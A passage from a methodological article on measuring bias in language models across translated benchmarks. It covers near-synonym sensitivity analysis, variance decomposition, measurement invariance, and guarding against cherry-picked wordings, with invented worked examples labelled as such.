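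Changing names is another way to separate a cue to the group from the wording. In a second experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in short biographies. Black names made the models 3.1 percentage points more likely to call a person hireable, whereas the dialect had made them much less likely to. If the dialect mattered only as a sign of race, we would expect both effects to go in the same direction. But developers may have trained the models to avoid discrimination by name, which is easier to notice than discrimination by dialect, so the contrast doesn't prove that the dialect effect is separate from race.

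### Hard cases

A slur and a neutral group name can refer to the same people, but using the slur expresses contempt. A model that predicts hostile text after a slur may simply have learned how people who use slurs write, so the prediction is weak evidence of how it treats the group under a neutral name. If a model gave a job applicant a lower rating because a referee had used a slur for them, that would be a bias, because the applicant would suffer for the referee's contempt.

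"Disabled person" and "person with a disability" are both standard, and people disagree about which is more respectful. There is no reason to treat the score from either phrase as the true one. Both refer to the same group in a similar register, so a difference between their scores is plausibly an artefact, perhaps of length or word order. It could still have a social cause if, for example, one phrase is more common in medical texts and the other in texts by activists.

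The closest evidence comes from Hofmann and colleagues, who tested prompts that named African Americans directly. GPT-2 and T5 produced more positive associations when the prompts used "the Black people" than when they used other phrasings, such as "people who are Black". Because these phrasings name the same group and differ only in small grammatical ways, it would be hard to argue that one score reflects the model's real bias and the other is an error.

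**"Policeman" and "police officer".** Step 2 fails because "policeman" leaves out women. The word's meaning explains why a model predicts "he" after "policeman", so the prediction isn't evidence of a stereotype. In Bommasani and Liang's terms, the unbiased reference is different for each title. For "policeman" it would be entirely male, while for "police officer" a researcher could choose an even split or the actual share of women in the police.

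A job title's grammatical gender doesn't always match the people it covers. The grammatically masculine Icelandic word for "nurse" covers both sexes, so a model's preference for "she" after it can still reveal a stereotype. A translator has to check whom a title covers in use as well as its grammatical form.

### Whether benchmark scores match realistic use

The harm to users depends on what models do outside benchmarks. Lum and colleagues compared a standard test of gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary product users, and English-learning exercises. The standard test gives a model a fragment such as "accountant is" and compares the probabilities the model assigns to male and female words. In the realistic tasks, the model wrote a text about someone in the occupation, and the researchers counted the pronouns.

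They used three scores for each task. If p(m) and p(f) are the shares of male and female words or texts for an occupation, the scores are

neutrality = average of |p(m) − p(f)|

skew = average of [p(m) − p(f)]

stereotype = average of [share matching the stereotype − share contradicting it]

For example, if a model makes 80% of engineers and 20% of nurses male, its neutrality score is 0.6, its skew is 0 and its stereotype score is 0.6. Despite the name, a higher neutrality score means the model is further from an even split.

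Lum and colleagues ranked seven models by each score and correlated the standard rankings with the realistic ones. The nine correlations ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. None was statistically significant, but with only seven models, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be so. The study therefore can't rule out a moderate relationship, but it doesn't support assuming a strong one. The realistic tasks also predicted one another poorly, with average correlations between 0.04 and 0.18.

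Lum and colleagues gave the Llama-2 models ten versions of each prompt, for example asking for a story about a "young person" instead of a "child". Scores varied more between versions of the short standard test than between versions of any realistic task. A large effect of word choice in a short benchmark may therefore shrink when a model writes a whole text. The versions differed in more than near-synonyms, though, so the study doesn't show how much of the variation came from them.

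Wording can have larger effects in other realistic settings. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models rate the same matched tweets for 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. DeepSeek-V3's average effect size was about 52% larger when it rated both versions of a tweet together instead of separately. The other two models also showed larger gaps on most traits. A benchmark that scores each wording separately could therefore underestimate the harm in a hiring tool that compares applicants directly.

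## How to run a sensitivity analysis on word choice

A sensitivity analysis repeats a measurement under several defensible choices to see which conclusions hold. In a translated bias benchmark, those choices include every near-synonym that native speakers would accept. For example, a team can score the same test with "flic" and with "policier" and check whether its conclusions change. No study seems to have followed all the steps below for a translated benchmark, but researchers already use most of them separately.

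### Describing the intended meaning

Translators can't tell whether "flic" is a good translation of "cop" until they know what "cop" should convey in the item. The team therefore starts by writing a short note on each source word. The note for "cop" might be "a police officer of any rank and either sex; informal; neither friendly nor hostile".

In *Towards Massive Multilingual Holistic Bias*, Tan, Hansanti and colleagues (2024) used notes like these to build a dataset of about 6 million sentences in eight languages. They combined sentence templates with nouns and 514 words or phrases that describe people, and gave translators a worksheet with the intended sense of each description. "Caucasian", for example, can refer to people from the Caucasus or to people of European ancestry, and the worksheet specified the second sense.

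For each language, a senior linguist prepared the task and anticipated problems, and a junior linguist translated. The junior linguist had to look up the nuances of possible synonyms in professionally edited dictionaries of both languages and justify every word choice in writing. Tan and colleagues also warned translators against inventing a context for a word, because people tend to settle on the first situation they think of and overlook others.

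In Spanish, "friends" is "amigos" or "amigas" depending on gender. "Amistades" (friendships) would avoid specifying gender, but it was rejected because it doesn't mean quite the same thing, and the translation instructions put accuracy before convenience.

For a sensitivity analysis, this method's worksheet needs a column for the attitude a word expresses, which it lacks even though the instructions ask translators to preserve connotations. It also needs room for more than one translation of each grammatical form, so that acceptable synonyms the translator decided against can be tested too.

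### Collecting candidates

Next, several translators work from the notes without seeing one another's choices. In a November 2026 audit, Sun had GPT-4o, DeepL and Google Translate independently translate search terms into Spanish, French and German. Sun kept translations whose similarity to the English term, measured with a multilingual language model, was above 0.8. People reviewed disagreements and ambiguous forms.

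Sun used these terms to find Reddit posts and did not test whether other attribute words would have changed the results. Disagreements between systems are the most useful for a sensitivity analysis. If two systems produce "policier" and one produces "flic", the team keeps both for the next step. The team should be careful with a similarity cut-off, which could reject a rare colloquial word and still accept a pair like "slim" and "skinny", even though they express different attitudes.

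Translation systems may also agree because they learned from similar texts. At least two human translators should therefore add candidates, including informal ones.

### Whether AI should write the candidates

A language model could produce many more versions than human translators, but it might also add its own biases. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues raised this objection in *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (June 2026), and they considered the risk particularly severe for sentences about stereotypes. Rewriting all the benchmark sentences by hand was not feasible either, so they left them unchanged. They varied their prompts, creating 54 variants by combining three openings, three sets of instructions, three endings and two orderings of the parts.

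Ferrara, Picascia and colleagues (2025), in *What's Taboo for You?*, asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase 23,347 English sentences containing slurs, slang and other sensitive expressions. They didn't tell it to soften anything. Linguists rated a sample of originals and paraphrases on a four-level scale: formal or polite, informal, derogatory, and taboo. On average, paraphrases were 1.7 levels milder than the originals for taboo sentences and 0.87 levels milder for derogatory ones.

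Some of this comes from the scale, since a taboo sentence can only move down and a formal one can only move up. But formal sentences moved up by only 0.16 levels, so most of the change was towards milder language.

Asking a model to preserve the original style helps only partly. When models from three companies rewrote personal stories in *Voice Under Revision* (2026), the stories moved towards a common, more document-like register. Instructions to preserve the writer's voice reduced the changes by only about a third.

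A model that softens the words it suggests could distort a sensitivity analysis in two ways. If it rarely suggests words like "flic", the range of scores will look too narrow. If it softens "violent" but not "gentle", the stereotype weakens and the average score shifts.

Stepanova and colleagues provide some contrary evidence. They told their models not to correct the stereotypes, and native speakers accepted most of the paraphrases they checked. But that doesn't show the attitude stayed the same, because one paraphrase of "talk a lot" was "chatter constantly".

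The objection is convincing for AI paraphrases that nobody checks. It is weaker for single words that a model suggests and native speakers approve, and checking a list of words takes far less work than rewriting a benchmark. Leaving the sentences unchanged avoids the added bias, but even 54 versions of the instructions can't show whether "flic" and "policier" give different scores. A reasonable compromise is to ask AI for words, explicitly including informal and critical ones, without using any model that the team plans to test.

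### Rating candidates without seeing the scores

Native speakers then judge each candidate in its full sentence. They should rate separately whether the word has the intended meaning, what attitude it expresses and how formal it is. They must not see any bias scores, because someone who knows that "flic" produces an awkward result may find reasons to reject it.

This step can follow the rating procedure used by Ferrara and colleagues. Two of their ten linguists rated each sentence without knowing which sentences were paraphrases, and they could answer "difficult to say". As a further safeguard, Stepanova and colleagues mixed ten deliberately wrong pairs into each set to check that people were paying attention. Three raters per word would be better than two, since fluent speakers often disagree about whether a translation preserves a stereotype.

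The team can then sort the accepted words into close matches, which fit the note in meaning, attitude and formality, and broader matches, which have the right meaning but differ in attitude or formality. If the note for "cop" specifies an informal word, "flic" is a close match and "policier" is a broader one.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats different wordings as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing. Averaging scores over several close matches reduces the influence of any one word, but averaging "flic" with "policier" mixes two registers, and the result depends on how many words of each kind are on the list. The team should therefore report the result for close matches first, then show how it changes when broader matches are added.

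### Scoring contrast words and shared words separately

The team scores every accepted word, changing one position at a time. The table shows this for a French item in the style of StereoSet.

| What changes | Stereotyped sentence | Counter-stereotyped sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (main version) | Le policier était violent | Le policier était doux |
| Shared word | Le flic était violent | Le flic était doux |
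| Stereotyped contrast word | Le policier était brutal | Le policier était doux |
| Counter-stereotyped contrast word | Le policier était violent | Le policier était gentil |
| Shared word and one contrast word | Le flic était brutal | Le flic était doux |

The analysis needs separate results for contrast words and shared words because contrast words usually change the score more, and a combined result could hide this difference. If the score includes a second contrast, as in Stepanova and colleagues' method, the words for the opposite trait also need alternatives.

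With three candidates in each of the three positions, changing one position at a time gives seven versions of an item, including the main one, while testing every combination gives 27. The team should test at least some combinations, because an informal noun may fit better with an informal adjective than with a formal one.

A whole benchmark has too many possible combinations of word choices to test them all, but the team only needs a score for each version of each item. It can then pick one version of each item at random, calculate the benchmark's average score, and repeat this 1,000 times. The spread of the averages shows how much the result would vary if translators chose independently for each item. Since a translator may follow a consistent style, the team should also calculate the average with informal words throughout and with formal words throughout.

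### What to report

Three figures summarise the results:

- **The range**, from the lowest to the highest score among the accepted versions. A longer list tends to give a wider range, so the number of versions belongs next to it.
- **The share of versions in which the sign holds.** If a model prefers the stereotype on average, this is the share of versions in which it still does. The figure ignores how strong the preference is.
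- **The effect of removing each word**, which is the average without that word minus the average with all words. A large value means that the conclusion relies on a single choice.

A team that compares two languages should run this analysis in both, because the English benchmark also uses only one of several possible wordings. The team can then compare the gap between the languages with the noise floor, and check how well item scores carry over from one wording to another within each language, as well as from one language to the other.

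### An example with three models

Suppose a team tests models A, B and C with four accepted wordings of a French benchmark. The numbers in this example are invented. A score above 0.50 means the model prefers the stereotype.

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
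| C | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.52 |

On average, model A scores 0.01 higher than both B and C. When the team compares the models within each wording, one of these leads looks more reliable than the other.

| Claim | Result across the wordings | Does it survive? |
|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | A leads by 0.01 in all four | Yes, for these wordings |
| A scores higher than C | A leads in three and trails by 0.04 in one | No |
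| B and C score the same | B leads by 0.05 in one, C by 0.05 in another, and two are ties | Only on average |
| A prefers the stereotype | Above 0.50 in three and exactly 0.50 in one | Mostly; the preference disappears once but never reverses |
| B prefers the stereotype | Above 0.50 in three and below it in one | No |
| C prefers the stereotype | Above 0.50 in two, exactly 0.50 in one and below it in one | No |

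Removing one wording at a time confirms that A's lead over B is more robust than its lead over C. Without wording 1, A averages 0.520, B 0.510 and C 0.527, so C moves into first place. A stays ahead of B whichever wording the team removes.

The ranking of models can therefore stay the same even when their scores change with the wording. A's score varies by 0.06, six times its lead over B, but the lead stays the same because each wording changes both models' scores by the same amount. A comparison with English would be less reliable. If A scored 0.54 on the English version, it would appear more biased in French under wording 1, less biased under wordings 2 and 3, and equally biased under wording 4.

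Even A's lead over B needs further checks. If each model were equally likely to lead under each wording, one of them would lead in all four about one time in eight. All four wordings use the same items, and different items might reverse such a small lead. The team can test this by repeatedly resampling the items and recalculating the difference.

### Dividing the variance

Comparing every pair becomes impractical with more models and wordings. Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, estimates how much each part of a test contributes to the variation in scores. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains how to apply it to AI systems that grade texts. The same approach works for a bias benchmark if we treat the models as what we want to tell apart, as *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) does with AI systems in benchmarks.

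We can describe each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model + item + wording + model × item + model × wording + item × wording + remainder

The "wording" part is how much a wording raises or lowers the scores of all models. The "model × wording" part is how much it affects one model differently from the others. If V stands for the variance of each part, and the team averages over n_i items and n_w wordings, the error in comparing models is

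error for rankings = V(model × item) / n_i + V(model × wording) / n_w + V(remainder) / (n_i × n_w)

The error in a model's level also includes the parts that shift all models together:

error for levels = error for rankings + V(item) / n_i + V(wording) / n_w + V(item × wording) / (n_i × n_w)

A wording that raises every model's score by 0.03 adds to the second error but not the first, so rankings often stay the same even when scores change.

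In the three-model example, each score is an average over items, so the scores vary only by model and wording. Differences between the models' averages account for 4% of the total squared variation, differences between the wordings for 50%, and the model × wording interaction for 46%. The models' averages differ by less than we would expect from the interaction alone, so the estimated variance between models is zero. But A still leads B under every wording. The interaction comes entirely from C, which follows a different pattern from A and B. A team should therefore compare individual pairs of models as well as looking at how the total variation divides.

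You can also use the formulas to decide whether to add items or wordings. In this invented example, V(model × item) and V(remainder) are both 0.02, and V(model × wording) is 0.0004. The last column gives the square root of the error for rankings, which is on the same scale as the scores.

| Items | Wordings | Item versions to score | Typical error in a model's relative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.024 |
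| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.020 |
| 200 | 4 | 800 | 0.015 |

Using four wordings of each item reduces the error more than using ten times as many items, and it requires scoring fewer than half as many versions. *Ask Which, Not How Good* similarly argues that adding items does not correct for an AI judge that treats one system differently from another.

Adding items does not reduce the effect of word choice when the same choice applies to the whole benchmark, for example when every item contains the word for "police officer" or the translator always chooses formal words. Adding items does help if each item has its own near-synonyms and the translator chooses independently, because the effects of the choices partly cancel out. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses a calculation for this second case, and also separates out the variation between repeated runs. Probability scores normally need only one run,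 but answers generated with some randomness need several, because with a single run, random variation looks like an effect of wording.

Kishore shows that repeated runs alone can be misleading. In simulated data, repeated ratings by the same model with the same instructions agreed closely (typically 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). When Kishore also counted differences between models and between instructions as error, the reliability of a single rating was only 0.74. Five runs raised it to 0.78, while four ratings from two models with two versions of the instructions raised it to 0.88.

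Four wordings are too few to estimate the variance between wordings well. Kishore's estimate from four versions of the instructions was 0.053, with a 95% range of 0.016 to 0.996. Kishore recommends six to ten checked versions. If a language has fewer acceptable words for a police officer, the team can test all of them and limit its conclusions to those words.

### Whether two versions measure the same thing

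Test designers faced these problems long before language models existed. They call a test measurement invariant if people with the same underlying trait have the same distribution of scores whatever group they belong to. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) gives the definition that William Meredith published in 1993. Applied to a translated benchmark, it becomes

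distribution of scores, given the true bias and the language = distribution of scores, given the true bias

Once we know how biased a model is, knowing the language of the test should not help us predict its score. Kumar describes the noise floor and carry-over as simple checks of this condition.

Weaker forms of invariance allow some comparisons but not others. Suppose a model's expected score is

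score = starting level + slope × true bias

If two wordings have the same slope but different starting levels, the gap between two models stays the same while their scores shift. This is called metric invariance. A and B behave this way in the example, but C does not. If the slopes also differ, the gaps are not comparable either. We never observe the true bias, so a team has to infer the slopes and starting levels from many items and models.

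The related idea of differential item functioning helps to find the items responsible. An item shows differential item functioning if people with the same ability or trait respond to it differently depending on their group. *Differential Item Functioning*, edited by Paul Holland and Howard Wainer, is a standard source. Avi Allalouf, Ronald Hambleton and Stephen Sireci studied the causes of differential item functioning in translated verbal items in 1999.

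Dhar and colleagues applied the idea to AI benchmarks. To correct for one language being harder overall, they used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors. They then measured how far the difficulty of every other item had shifted from English. On average across languages, 48.3% of the mathematics items and 31.8% of the general knowledge items had shifted significantly.

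A bias benchmark could use preference for the stereotype instead of difficulty. Suppose the anchor items' scores fall by an average of 0.02 from English to French, while the score for the item about the violent police officer falls by 0.15, giving it a corrected shift of −0.13. The team can then try the other accepted words. If using "brutal" removes most of the shift, the choice of "violent" is a likely cause. If the shift remains with every word, a different association in French becomes a more plausible explanation.

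However, this method can't detect an effect that all items share. If a translator uses formal words throughout, the anchor items shift too, and the correction removes the effect. The method also needs many models. Dhar and colleagues used just over 100 models per benchmark, whereas Kumar's comparison of bias scores used ten.

### Cost, and the danger of picking favourable wordings

People's time is likely to cost more than computing. Suppose a benchmark has 200 items with three positions each and three candidates per position, which makes 1,800 words to judge. With three raters and 20 seconds per judgement, the ratings take 30 hours per language. Changing one position at a time gives 1,400 item versions, or 2,800 short sentences for each model to score. Words that occur in several items save some of this work. A team with little money could start with the contrast words in a random sample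 of 50 items.

The amount of computation rises quickly when models write out their answers. Marcuzzi and colleagues generated 25 answers for each of their 54 variants, or 1,350 per original prompt, and limited that experiment to three small models.

A list of acceptable words also makes it easier to manipulate the result. Suppose each item in the 200-item benchmark has three acceptable versions, whose scores are roughly normally distributed around the item's average with a standard deviation of 0.10. If a translator picks one version of each item at random, the benchmark's average will typically change by about 0.007. If a developer always picks the version with the lowest score, the average falls by about 0.085, even though native speakers would accept every word. That drop is nearly three times the largest average drop between languages in Kumar's data.

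Critics of a result could manipulate the list too, making almost any finding look fragile by adding unusual words until the sign reverses in one version.

The team can avoid both problems by finalizing the list before any model sees the items. It publishes a dated record of the notes, candidate words, ratings and rule for accepting a word, and names the main version and the figures it will report. If someone later finds a mistake, such as a word with an offensive second meaning, the team reports the results with and without that word. Any trial run of the procedure should use items that will not appear in the final test, so that early scores can't influence the list.
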